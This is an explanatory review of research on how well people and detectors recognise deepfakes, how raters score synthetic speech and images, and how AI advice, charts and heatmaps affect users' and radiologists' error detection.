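A few years ago, software seemed clearly better than people at telling synthetic media from real media. In *Unmasking Illusions* (2024), people correctly judged 65.6% of audiovisual deepfakes, and all five AI detectors did significantly better. One detector listed in *How Good is ChatGPT at Audiovisual Deepfake Detection* (2024) reached 97.5%.

Detectors do well when the fakes resemble their training data. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of altered faces. The two that analyse movement over time reached an AUC of 0.94 and 0.92 on CelebDF++, but only 0.50 (chance) and 0.63 on the new clips. The best of the nine, GenD-PE, scored 0.70 on the new clips. The participants' d′ corresponds to an AUC of about 0.71, so students watching five seconds of silent video did about as well as the best detector.

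People and software found different clips difficult. The estimates for people in this table assume that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width.

| Generator | Released | Synthetic clips people caught | People's AUC (estimated) | GenD-PE's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | January 2026 | 76.5% | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Wan 2.6 | December 2025 | 75.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Kling 3.0 | February 2026 | 58.5% | 0.74 | 0.71 |
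| Veo 3.1 | January 2026 | 47.5% | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| LTX 2.3, from text | March 2026 | 45.4% | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| LTX 2.3, from a real first frame | March 2026 | 25.2% | 0.51 | 0.82 |

The LTX clips that people couldn't distinguish from real ones were among the easiest for the detector GenD-PE to identify, so they contain measurable traces that people can't see. The reverse was true of Grok Imagine's clips, on which another detector scored 0.14, meaning it usually rated real videos as more likely to be fake than Grok's. A reviewer who combined human judgement with a detector might catch more fakes, but would have to decide which to believe when they disagreed.

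### Clues and why they stop working

Published lists of clues to synthetic images and video include mismatched irises, irregular teeth, odd ears or earrings, strange hair, inconsistent skin and lighting, and lips that don't match the sound. People don't necessarily work through such a list. In a 2023 study by Pocol and colleagues, described in *Human vs. AI*, participants mostly explained their decisions by pointing to an obviously suspicious object or to their general impression of the image.

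Klein, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Real or Synthetic?*, tracked the eyes of people watching real and AI-generated clips. Faults in how living things moved drew more attention than distorted textures. This may help explain why a talking head that barely moves is hard to judge, even if its skin is slightly wrong.

Some clues make people more or less likely to call a voice human without helping them tell real voices from synthetic ones. UK listeners in the study by Lavan and colleagues thought British accents sounded more human than American ones, whether the voice was real or synthetic. A scammer could exploit this by giving a synthetic voice the victim's own accent. Knowing the language does seem to help people tell real from synthetic, but only slightly. Cooke and colleagues' participants correctly classified 55.3% of audio clips in languages they spoke and 52.3% of those in other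 languages.

People also consider whether the content is plausible, which is a poor guide when real events are surprising. In Groh and colleagues' study, the real video that people most often mistook for a fake showed Barack Obama talking to Dmitry Medvedev without realising his microphone was on. The most convincing fake showed Donald Trump talking about his respect for women.

The visible faults in a synthetic image depend on the generator that made it. Counting fingers helps only with generators that draw hands badly, and developers have good reason to fix well-known faults. Once they do, counting fingers may mislead people, because a viewer who finds five fingers takes this as evidence that the picture is real.

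Researchers can test whether learning to detect one generator's output helps with another's more clearly in software than in people, because they can control exactly what software learns from. In *HumanForge* (2026), a detector trained on clips from Kling learned to recognise Kling's videos rather than synthetic video in general. It correctly classified 98.75% of other Kling clips, but about 50% of the clips from most other generators.

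It is hard to predict how training a detector on one generator's clips will affect its performance on another's. Shykula and colleagues retrained the detector GenD-PE on clips that the open-source generator HunyuanVideo 1.5 had made from real first frames. Its AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on Grok Imagine and from 0.77 to 0.96 on Veo 3.1, although it had not been trained on clips from either. On the LTX clips made from real first frames, its AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.67. (These figures leave out the official speeches, some of which were used in training.) Training on those LTX clips instead lowered the average AUC across all generators from 0.76 to 0.72.

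### Why test conditions change the score

In Klein and colleagues' study, 36 observers reliably picked out the synthetic clips, which seems to contradict the claim that people do no better than chance. But the observers saw clips in pairs and had to choose the synthetic one, which is easier than judging one clip alone.

A pair gives the observer twice as much evidence. If Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve that lies below x, the expected accuracy is:

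one clip at a time, with no leaning: Φ(d′/2)

two clips, one of them synthetic: Φ(d′/√2)

These formulas give scores of 65% and 71% for the d′ of 0.77 in the DF26 experiment. Someone with no sensitivity would score 50% in either format.

The other reason is that a bias towards answering "real" can't affect a choice between two clips. An observer who finds both convincing still has to choose the less convincing one. A person scrolling through a feed can accept both as real, and usually has no genuine version of the same scene to compare.

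The observers did best when they could see the clips and worst when they had only the sound. Groh and colleagues found that people could tell real from fake better with audio than with silent video, but their silent videos were real footage with altered lips, and their listeners were familiar with the speakers. Neither ranking is likely to hold for every kind of fake.

The "no better than chance" summary therefore fits the faces from 2022, the feed-like survey, Lavan and colleagues' edited clones and the LTX clips made from real first frames. People did better than chance, though still unreliably, at telling Barrington and colleagues' clones and clips from most of the 2025 and 2026 video generators from real recordings.

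#### The mix of items

How people judge an item also depends on the other items in the test. Lavan and colleagues used the same 40 human voices in all of their experiments. Listeners labelled 81% of them as human when the other voices were generic AI voices, 62% when the others were clones, and 72% when the others were a mix of both. A human voice seems more human next to an obviously artificial one, and listeners who hear convincing clones may start to doubt all the voices.

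Groh and colleagues showed some participants 4 fabricated speeches out of 20 and others 16, without telling them the number. Those who saw more fakes were 7.2 percentage points more accurate on real speeches and 5.8 points less accurate on fakes, which means they answered "real" more readily. This may be because people expect about half of the items in a test to be fake and adjust their answers to match. Participants in the DF26 experiment were not told the proportion either, but most of them called roughly half of the clips real, which was the correct proportion.

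This habit suits a test in which half the items are synthetic. When fakes are rare, most suspicions would be wrong, just as most reviewers' flags are wrong when errors are rare. If 10 of 1,000 videos were synthetic, people who judged like the DF26 participants would catch about 5 of them and call about 238 real ones fake. It is then sensible to lean strongly towards "real", though this means missing most of the fakes.

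#### Attention

Outside a test, people rarely ask themselves whether a recording is real. In their fifth experiment, Groh and colleagues showed 200 people the speeches with software voices and asked only what came to mind. Participants expressed suspicion about 32.4% of the fake videos with sound and 6% of the real ones. When participants in the second experiment were asked directly whether a video was real, they caught 72% of such fakes and wrongly suspected 14% of the real videos.

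By these figures, d′ was about 1.7 with the question and 1.1 without it, while c was about 0.2 with it and 1.0 without it. Most of the difference comes from the change in leaning, which c measures. Some participants may also have had doubts that they didn't write down. But 86.5% of the responses to a crude fake, in which a man's face and glasses visibly changed shape, mentioned that something was wrong.

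With audio alone, participants expressed doubts about only 13.0% of the synthetic recordings and 8.6% of the real ones, compared with 7.3% and 4.8% for transcripts. Showing people the crude fake at the start instead of the end raised false suspicions of real speeches by 6.3 percentage points. It also appeared to raise correct suspicions by 7.4 points, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.057). A warning about deepfakes might similarly make people more doubtful of both real and fake material.

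### What training changes

Familiarity with synthetic media doesn't seem to help people much in recognizing it. In the final version of the feed-like survey, *As Good as a Coin Toss*, people who said they were highly familiar with synthetic media were right 51.9% of the time, compared with 51.1% for those who were unfamiliar with it. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) links overconfidence in judging AI-generated videos to a greater willingness to share them.

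Practice with feedback produces small gains. In Groh and colleagues' first experiment, which revealed the answer after every speech, accuracy rose by 0.12 percentage points per speech, or just under 4 points from the first to the last. Accuracy didn't rise in the second and third experiments, where participants learned the answers only at the end. But it rose by 0.3 points per item in the experiment with actors' voices, which also gave no feedback along the way. Some people may therefore learn simply by hearing many examples.

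Groh and colleagues also describe a study of 94 people in which media literacy training raised accuracy by 24 percentage points. The test had 25 deepfakes and only 4 real videos, so someone who couldn't tell them apart could gain the same 24 points by answering "fake" 83% of the time instead of 50%. The course for intelligence analysts did improve sensitivity, but only by 0.36, about half of the DF26 participants' d′ of 0.77. Neither result shows that the skill would last or would work on the next generator.

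Training might also have to suit the listener's age. Cooke and colleagues found that older people were less accurate, especially when a clip had sound, and suggested hearing loss as a possible cause. Barrington and colleagues, however, found that age had no effect on how well people recognised cloned voices.

Training people to check where a recording came from would depend less on which generator made it. A fake with perfect skin and lip movements may have no traceable source, or may show a speech that no reporter at the event remembers. Cooke and colleagues recommend this kind of training, but their survey deliberately left out captions, comments and any chance to look something up. The survey's scores therefore measure how well people judge by eye and ear alone, and people who can search for the original may do much better.

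## Scoring generated images and speech for errors and quality

In the experiments on synthetic media, participants judged whether a person or a machine had made something. Developers of image and speech generators also ask people to rate outputs that the raters know are synthetic. Raters judge whether an output fits the request and how good it is, usually by scoring each output or choosing the better of two. Developers use these judgments to compare and train models.

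### Mean opinion scores

In a *mean opinion score* (MOS) test, listeners hear speech clips one at a time and rate each from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The score is the average of the N ratings:

MOS = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

Suppose ten listeners give a clip two 5s, five 4s, two 3s and a 2. The MOS is 3.8 and the standard deviation, s, is 0.92. For ten ratings, the 95% confidence interval is:

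MOS ± 2.26 × s/√N = 3.8 ± 2.26 × 0.92/√10 = 3.8 ± 0.66

The interval runs from about 3.1 to 4.5, so another clip that scored 4.1 might be no better. With 100 listeners and the same spread of ratings, the interval would run from about 3.6 to 4.0.

The interval accounts only for chance variation in which listeners took part. It also assumes that the step from "bad" to "fair" is as large as the step from "good" to "very good". Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, recommend statistical tests that use only the order of the ratings. They also warn that "naturalness", which many tests ask about, means different things to different listeners, and that ratings can depend on a clip's volume or on how much the listener likes the speaker.

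### The same clip in different company

Listeners tend to use the whole rating scale, however good or bad the clips are. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) measured this tendency in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*. An earlier test had mixed clips from 187 systems, most of them programs that turn text into speech or convert one voice into another, but some of them human recordings. The researchers ran new tests with only the top-scoring 93, 46, 23 and 11 systems from that test.

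No clip from the best 11 systems had received a score of 1 in the original test, but listeners who heard only those 11 systems gave many 1s. The system that came last among them scored 1.28 points lower than it had originally. The largest gain in any of the new tests was 0.15 points, for a professional audiobook narrator. Listeners kept some sense of absolute quality, since they still gave high scores more often than low ones.

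The original score came from 304 ratings, so chance could explain only about a tenth of a point of the 1.28-point drop. The new tests also had different listeners, which might explain more. But the system had already lost 0.89 points in the test with 23 systems, and the researchers recruited listeners for both new tests in the same way. The further loss of 0.39 points was therefore probably because listeners rated the system alongside better ones.

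The smaller tests also revealed differences that the large one had hidden.

| Systems in the test | Ratings per system | Significant differences among the best 11 (out of 55 pairs) | Rank correlation with the original order of the best 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original test) | 304 | 2 | – |
| 93 | 128 | 11 | 0.83 |
| 46 | 256 | 17 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 384 | 25 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 384 | 25 | 0.31 |

The test with 93 systems found more differences among the best 11 than the original did, even though each system received fewer than half as many ratings. Part of the increase may be due to the researchers' correction for multiple comparisons, which becomes stricter as the number of comparisons grows. The falling correlation shows that the original test provided little information about the order of the best systems. A developer trying to find the best of several good systems should therefore compare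 only good systems, and expect some of them to get low scores.

Scores from separate tests are not comparable. Cooper and Yamagishi point out that the speech system Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 in the 2018 paper that introduced it, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 one. Those studies differed in listeners, sentences and training data, so the figures don't show how much of the fall came from better competitors. A new system's 4.2 is therefore no evidence that it beats an older system's 4.0 from another paper. Cooper and colleagues advise researchers to include rival systems in their own tests instead of quoting published scores.

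Fixed points of comparison don't entirely solve this. In a MUSHRA test, listeners compare several versions of the same sound, including a high-quality reference and deliberately degraded versions called anchors. *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025) found that one group of listeners rated the same muffled audio substantially lower when it served as an anchor than when it appeared among other muffled clips. Their training had mentioned the anchors, which may have led them to mark those clips down. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024), which collected 246,000 ratings of Hindi and Tamil speech, found that a labelled human reference also biases scores, because listeners reward speech for matching it. A synthetic voice could then lose points for pausing in a different but equally natural place.

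Programs that predict listeners' scores inherit these problems. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (2024) describes a competition to predict the scores that Cooper and Yamagishi had collected for the better systems. According to *Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities* (2025), the programs predicted these scores considerably less accurately than the original human ratings did. *The T05 System for The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (2024) says that a program may score good synthetic speech too low if its developers ignore listeners' tendency to use the whole scale.

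### Learning that a voice is AI

Ratings can also change when listeners learn whether a voice is human or AI. Coats (2026), in *Study*, an article for the trade publication Radio Ink, describes a test in which 1,326 weekly radio listeners heard voiceovers without knowing the source. The human and AI voices scored almost the same, but listeners' reactions to them diverged once they learned which was which. A blind score therefore doesn't predict how an audience will react to a labelled voice.

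Digital Trends' *Can AI audiobooks narrate better than humans?* describes a similar test of 1,005 audiobook fans, in which 61% rated an AI narration favourably and 53% a human one. But an AI audio company commissioned the survey. The AI version also gave each character a separate voice, while the human version had one narrator, so listeners may have preferred the larger cast.

Researchers usually tell listeners at the start of the speech tests that the voices are synthetic. Cooper and Yamagishi told everyone they would hear computer-generated voices, although five of the best 11 "systems" were human recordings. Listeners therefore judged human and synthetic clips under the same description, but the human recordings might have scored differently with an accurate label.

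### Choosing the better of two

In a *paired preference* test, people see or hear two outputs and choose the one they prefer. They don't have to decide what a score of 4 means, and the result for two systems doesn't depend on which others are in the test. *PrefSQA* (Fan and Williamson, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people compare two clips more easily and consistently than they score one.

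Researchers can turn many such choices into a single scale with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each output a hidden quality score s:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If two outputs have equal scores, people choose each one half the time. They choose the higher-scoring output 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1, and 88% of the time when they differ by 2.

Fan and Williamson used this model to train a program that predicts which of two clips listeners will prefer. The program also estimates its uncertainty about each clip, and its predictions move towards 50% as that uncertainty grows. It predicted 84% of listeners' choices in one collection of speech and 68% in another. When the researchers instead derived preferences from old MOS ratings, different programs tended to make mistakes on similar pairs, mostly those with nearly equal scores. The labels for such pairs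 may be wrong, so a program that chooses the better clip can be scored as wrong.

A small difference can produce a strong preference. If 90 of 100 listeners choose voice A over voice B, A may be far better, or B may have a faint hiss that nearly everyone notices. Cooper and Yamagishi describe a paired comparison as the extreme case of narrowing the range of quality in a test. Being preferred also doesn't show that an output is good. If a user asks for a picture of six chairs, and one model draws five and the other seven, raters asked to pick the better picture will still choose one, though both are wrong.

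When listeners split evenly between two voices, half may strongly prefer each one, or none may be able to tell them apart. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) separates these cases by letting listeners answer "no preference". It reports how often listeners chose either clip, as well as the balance between them, P(A) − P(B). The balance is 0 whether 50% choose each clip or 10% choose each and 80% have no preference, but the share expressing a preference falls from 100% to 20%. A developer could offer both voices in the first case and choose the cheaper one in the second.

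### How far image raters agree

Raters who choose at random will agree some of the time, so researchers often report kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected from chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.6.

How often raters agree depends heavily on which pairs researchers ask them to compare. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), raters decided which of two captions better matched its image, and two raters agreed 95% of the time on average. In many pairs, the two captions differed widely in quality, which made the choice easy.

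Measured agreement also depends on how ties are treated. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three people each compared the same 400 pairs of generated images. Two raters agreed 83.8% of the time when both chose an image, but κ was only 0.49 when "tie" counted as a third answer. The raters agreed fairly well on which image was better, but less on whether the difference was worth reporting. Agreement was higher in *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), where three raters were unanimous on 73.8% of 160 pairs and κ was 0.69.

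Leaving out cases where human raters disagree can make an automatic judge look more accurate. In *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026), two people compared 350 pairs of images. Their agreement was 0.60 on a scale similar to kappa, below the 0.667 that researchers conventionally require for even tentative conclusions. One automatic judge matched single raters 74.8% of the time, but 82.4% on pairs where both raters agreed.

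Raters differ more when they score images than when they choose between pairs. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that one person's average score for a set of images was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. One rater gave the extreme scores of 1 or 5 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. If two models' images go to different raters, one model could win just because its raters were more generous. Each person's ranking was somewhat closer to the group's when they compared pairs (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than when they gave scores (0.71 to 0.87).

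These disagreements limit how well an automatic judge can do. *Generation Navigator* (2026) trained an image generator using a judge that agreed with people on about 70.3% of the pairs that neither called a tie. Such a judge will sometimes reward the generator for an image that people like less.

### Errors that stand out and errors that need checking

Raters can also agree with one another and all miss the same mistake. Someone who asked for a red car can see at once that the car in the picture is blue, but has to count to tell whether a picture contains twelve people or thirteen. A wrong bar in a chart is even harder to spot because it looks like any other bar, so the viewer has to read its height off the axis and compare it with the data. Raters who quickly score how good an image looks will notice the blue car but probably miss the wrong bar.

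Image generators do badly on features that need checking, such as the accuracy of data in charts. *IGenBench* (2026) tested ten of them on infographics, pictures that combine data, text and decoration. On average, the models scored 0.54 for titles, 0.49 for chart types and 0.46 for decoration, but only 0.27 for putting items in the right order, 0.26 for drawing values correctly and 0.21 for including all the data. In *IMAGINE-E* (2025), an earlier comparison, no model drew a simple bar chart with the right values.

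The best model in *IGenBench* passed 90% of the individual checks, but only 49% of its infographics passed every check. Seven independent checks per infographic would produce about the same gap, since 0.9⁷ is 0.48. A reviewer who checked only one feature of each infographic would find no mistake in most of them, although about half contain one.

Chatbots often draw charts by writing and running code, which usually gets the bar heights right, but they can still plot the wrong data. *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts* (2025) tested language models on making charts from Statistics Netherlands tables and found that locating and processing the right data was the hardest part. A chart of the wrong table can look flawless, so a viewer could find the mistake only by checking the source.

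### How serious an error seems with the image in view

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, studied errors in descriptions of images. Twenty-five Chinese-speaking students rated the quality of descriptions from 0 to 100. The researchers told them that an AI had written the descriptions, but not that all of them contained errors. In fact, two people had written a correct description of each image, then changed one Chinese character to introduce an error in the pictured person's age or gender, or in the type or colour of a piece of clothing.

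Participants saw half of the descriptions next to the image and the other half next to the correct description. Lower scores mean that an error seemed more serious.

| Error | Average score with the image | Average score with the correct description |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25.2 | 25.7 |
| Colour of clothing | 32.7 | 38.5 |
| Age | 52.8 | 50.9 |
| Type of clothing | 53.4 | 59.3 |

These averages come from the study's statistical model. Seeing the image made errors in the colour and type of clothing seem about six points worse, but made no clear difference to the other two. A wrong colour may stand out more next to the actual colour than next to the word for it.

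Participants answered faster when they saw the image, and faster for gender and colour errors than for the others. The image saved about the same amount of time on every type of error, including colour errors. It may have saved time only because participants had one description to read with the image and two without it.

The scores depend both on whether participants noticed an error and on how serious they thought it was. A participant who gave 60 points to a description with the wrong type of coat may have missed the mistake or thought it trivial. The order of severity may also not hold in other studies. A 2020 study by van Miltenburg and colleagues, which used online workers and showed the correct description beside the image, found colour errors the most serious and age errors the least.

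Language models scored the errors differently from people. When given the image, GPT-4o scored colour errors about two points higher than age errors, whereas people scored them 20 points lower. If developers used GPT-4o to train a system that describes images, the training would do little to correct the colour mistakes that people mind most.

### Responding to errors in diagrams

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested what people do after seeing an AI make mistakes. In the first part of the experiment, 577 US adults looked at ten tasks that required an AI tool to turn a written request into a diagram of boxes and arrows. For each task, they saw the request and a sketch of the intended diagram, predicted whether the tool would succeed, and then saw the result. The researchers had planted errors in one, three or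 five of the ten diagrams, choosing either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then saw a summary of how often the tool had failed.

In the second part, participants could pay to use the tool on new diagrams and earn $0.50 for each success. They entered the most they would pay, and the computer drew a random price. If the price was no higher than their bid, they paid it and used the tool, so people do best by bidding what they think using the tool is worth. Participants didn't see their own results until the end, so their bids reflected only the errors in the first part.

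People who had seen more errors relied on the tool only slightly less. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Someone who cared only about money and expected the tool to keep succeeding 90%, 70% or 50% of the time would bid $0.45, $0.35 or $0.25. Participants had to write their own requests, so they may have doubted that they would succeed even with a good tool. But if that doubt had lowered all three of these values by the same proportion, the average bid would have fallen from $0.27 after one error to $0.15 after five.

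Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more than errors on complex ones, because a tool that fails at easy tasks is hard to predict. The average bid was $0.23 after simple-diagram errors and $0.25 after complex-diagram errors, a difference that could be due to chance. But errors on simple diagrams significantly lowered people's ratings of how useful they expected AI to be. People may therefore change their opinion of a tool without changing how much they will pay for it.

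The sketch and the summary made the errors obvious, so the experiment did not test whether people could find them. Outside an experiment, users respond only to the errors they notice, so someone who misses most of a tool's mistakes would have even less reason to stop using it than these participants had.

### Catching errors in AI-made charts

In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people with no training in data visualisation use ChatGPT to make charts about films or cars. Each person completed three tasks, such as showing a film investor which genres perform better, and wrote down three to five findings after each. The researchers considered 22 of the 178 charts unusable and another 20 barely usable. The charts averaged 1.89 design flaws each, most often missing units, unsuitable labels or axes that didn't start where they should.

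Participants tried to verify the data or calculations only three times in 60 sessions, mostly by asking ChatGPT for its equations or methods. They still rated their confidence in its output 3.73 out of 5 and their satisfaction 3.93. One participant called the charts "very understandable, clear and easy to understand", although the charts averaged 2.4 flaws each. Eight participants expressed some doubt about ChatGPT's output, including one who doubted complicated charts in particular, but participants usually checked only when something looked wrong.

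Two participants received almost identical line charts of film budgets and earnings that showed opposite trends, because one used yearly averages and the other yearly totals. Both were drawn correctly, but total spending can rise just because studios make more films. Nobody could have spotted this from a single chart unless it was labeled with the calculation used, which ChatGPT often left out.

Participants wrote down 11 false findings, roughly 4% to 6% of the total. They copied none of these from ChatGPT, and ten came from charts with design problems. A bad chart can mislead people even when the chatbot has said nothing false about it. The study doesn't show what share of errors people catch, because the researchers did not plant errors or count the ones participants noticed but didn't mention. A stricter test would change known values in otherwise good charts and ask people to find the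 changes.

Participants could not always fix the faults they noticed. When they asked ChatGPT to tidy up cluttered charts, 11 of 16 attempts failed. ChatGPT did not identify any of the 42 unusable or barely usable charts as faulty, and at most suggested an optional improvement.

A visible fault in a chart may not make people doubt the text beside it. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), which observed people checking data-driven articles with AI tools, found that they often dismissed a flawed chart but accepted the AI's written conclusions. This is reasonable if only the drawing is wrong, but if the AI used the wrong data, the conclusions are probably wrong too, and the text has no visible flaw to reveal the error. Participants who inspected the code behind the results were more selective about when to overrule the AI, though people who can read code may also know more about data.

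## Heatmaps and marks on medical images

Medical imaging allows a stricter test of whether people catch errors than the study of AI-made charts did. A biopsy or several years of follow-up can settle whether a scan shows cancer, and researchers can give radiologists wrong AI advice on purpose.

Many diagnostic programs suggest a diagnosis and also colour the scan with a heatmap, draw a box around a suspicious spot, or show a similar earlier case beside it. These additions are supposed to help a radiologist check the advice, but they can also make wrong advice more convincing.

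### How a program makes a heatmap

An AI model that classifies images calculates a score for each possible diagnosis. The simplest heatmap shows, for each pixel, how much one of these scores would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. This rate of change is called the gradient.

Many medical programs use a method called Grad-CAM, which works with larger patterns instead of single pixels. The later layers of the model contain coarse grids called feature maps, and each map records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the scan. Grad-CAM gives every feature map Aₖ a weight αₖ, which is the average gradient of S over the cells of that map. It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

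heat in a cell = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Suppose one map responds to ragged edges and has a weight of 0.8 for "cancer", while another responds to smooth, round shapes and has a weight of −0.3. A cell with values of 0.9 and 0.2 on these maps gets 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.66. A cell with values of 0.1 and 0.9 gets −0.19, which is negative, so its heat is set to zero. The program enlarges the grid to the size of the scan and overlays it in colour, often with red for high values and blue for low ones.

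Turning a model's calculations into a heatmap loses some information. A smooth shape that counted against cancer looks the same as an area that made no difference. Programs also often rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, as *An interpretable ultrasound-based deep learning system for early breast cancer* did before labelling the highest areas "hotspots". If a program rescales each scan separately, the highest value is always bright red, even when the model found almost nothing.

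### Why a plausible heatmap can be wrong

A heatmap is meant to show which parts of a scan affected the model's output. A map that highlights a tumour is misleading if the model relied on something else, and a radiologist can't tell this from the map.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether this kind of heatmap, also called a saliency map, depends on the model at all. They replaced what the model had learned with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output. A scrambled model can't recognise anything, so its heatmaps should change. They also trained models on randomly assigned labels, which leaves nothing meaningful to learn. Some methods produced maps that depended on neither the model nor the training data. Adebayo and colleagues compare these methods to edge detection, which traces the outlines in a picture without a trained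 model.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives an example in which a heatmap shows the outline of a bird however much of the model is scrambled, because the method multiplies the gradient by the picture itself. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a similar result with a handwritten zero. Many methods produced sensible-looking maps for a model that could only guess which digit it was, and only two methods fully passed the tests.

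Grad-CAM was one of the two that passed, but passing shows only that a map responds to changes in the model. The map may highlight the wrong features. Researchers still use the test on newer kinds of model, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

Medical papers often apply a weaker test by checking whether the heatmap highlights the places a radiologist would. *Different BI-RADS breast cancer diagnosis using MobileNetV1 and vision transformer* found that its maps highlighted masses and calcium deposits in malignant cases, and concluded that the model used medically relevant patterns. But a map can cover the right place without showing which feature there affected the score. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, heatmaps overlapped well with the tumours radiologists had outlined, and three radiologists' accuracy rose from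 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw the maps. They had already read the same scans without maps, so some of the gain could have come from practice.

### Boxes and similar cases

A box marks where the program has detected a possible abnormality, so a radiologist can check it by looking there. This makes a box easier to verify than a heatmap, but it doesn't help the radiologist find an abnormality that the program has missed. When the program instead shows a similar earlier case, the radiologist has to decide whether the two scans are alike in ways that matter for the diagnosis.

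Some programs add a score to each mark, and users can misread these scores. Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer.

A 2022 experiment tested 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI, which was right for about six and wrong for about two. Part of the experiment compared two ways of explaining the advice. Some physicians saw boxes around the important areas of the X-ray, and others saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis.

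| | Boxes | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

Across all cases, physicians were right 76% of the time with boxes and 71% with examples. The whole advantage of boxes came from cases where the advice was right. When it was wrong, about three quarters of diagnoses were wrong with either explanation, and the small difference between the two could be due to chance. Physicians also followed the advice faster when they saw boxes, whether or not it was right. They didn't rate the advice with boxes as significantly more useful, so they may not have noticed the effect.

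Every physician saw one of the two explanations, so the experiment can't show whether either is better than no explanation. Radiologists made the boxes and chose the examples by hand to imitate a very good AI. Real heatmaps are often vaguer and might persuade fewer people.

When the AI's advice was right, boxes helped the non-radiologists only if the AI's stated confidence was high, and helped the radiologists only if it was low. But the researchers had drawn tighter boxes and chosen more typical examples for high-confidence advice, so these results may reflect the quality of the explanation as much as the stated confidence percentage.

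### Wrong advice and experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether experience protects radiologists from automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

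| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to get the right answer. Inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than the others to follow an AI suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

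The radiologists had the supposed AI's help throughout, so the results don't show how they would have graded the 12 mammograms alone. Some of those mammograms may have been harder to grade. The run of ten correct suggestions probably encouraged trust, but the 30% error rate afterwards gave radiologists more chances to become suspicious than a good commercial product would. A screenshot published by ITNonline (2023) shows that the program displayed a heatmap, which evidently did not prevent the radiologists' errors. All of them had access to a heatmap, so its effect is unknown.

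Experience offered more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. In some scans, an AI had wrongly marked a harmless feature. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

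The most experienced readers may have done better here because of the type of advice. An expert can inspect a marked artery and recognise a harmless variation. A BI-RADS category summarises the whole mammogram, and neighbouring categories can be hard to tell apart, so an expert may find no single feature that proves a suggestion wrong.

### Whether heatmaps expose wrong advice

A faithful heatmap should be most useful when a model relies on the wrong part of an image. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment with a biased model that treated signs of age, such as low bone density, as evidence of pneumonia. The model's explanations highlighted areas outside the lungs, where a clinician would have no reason to look for pneumonia.

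The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure, looked at their chest X-rays and test results, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two patients without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a biased one. About half of the participants also saw the image explanations. Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time.

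| AI's predictions | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

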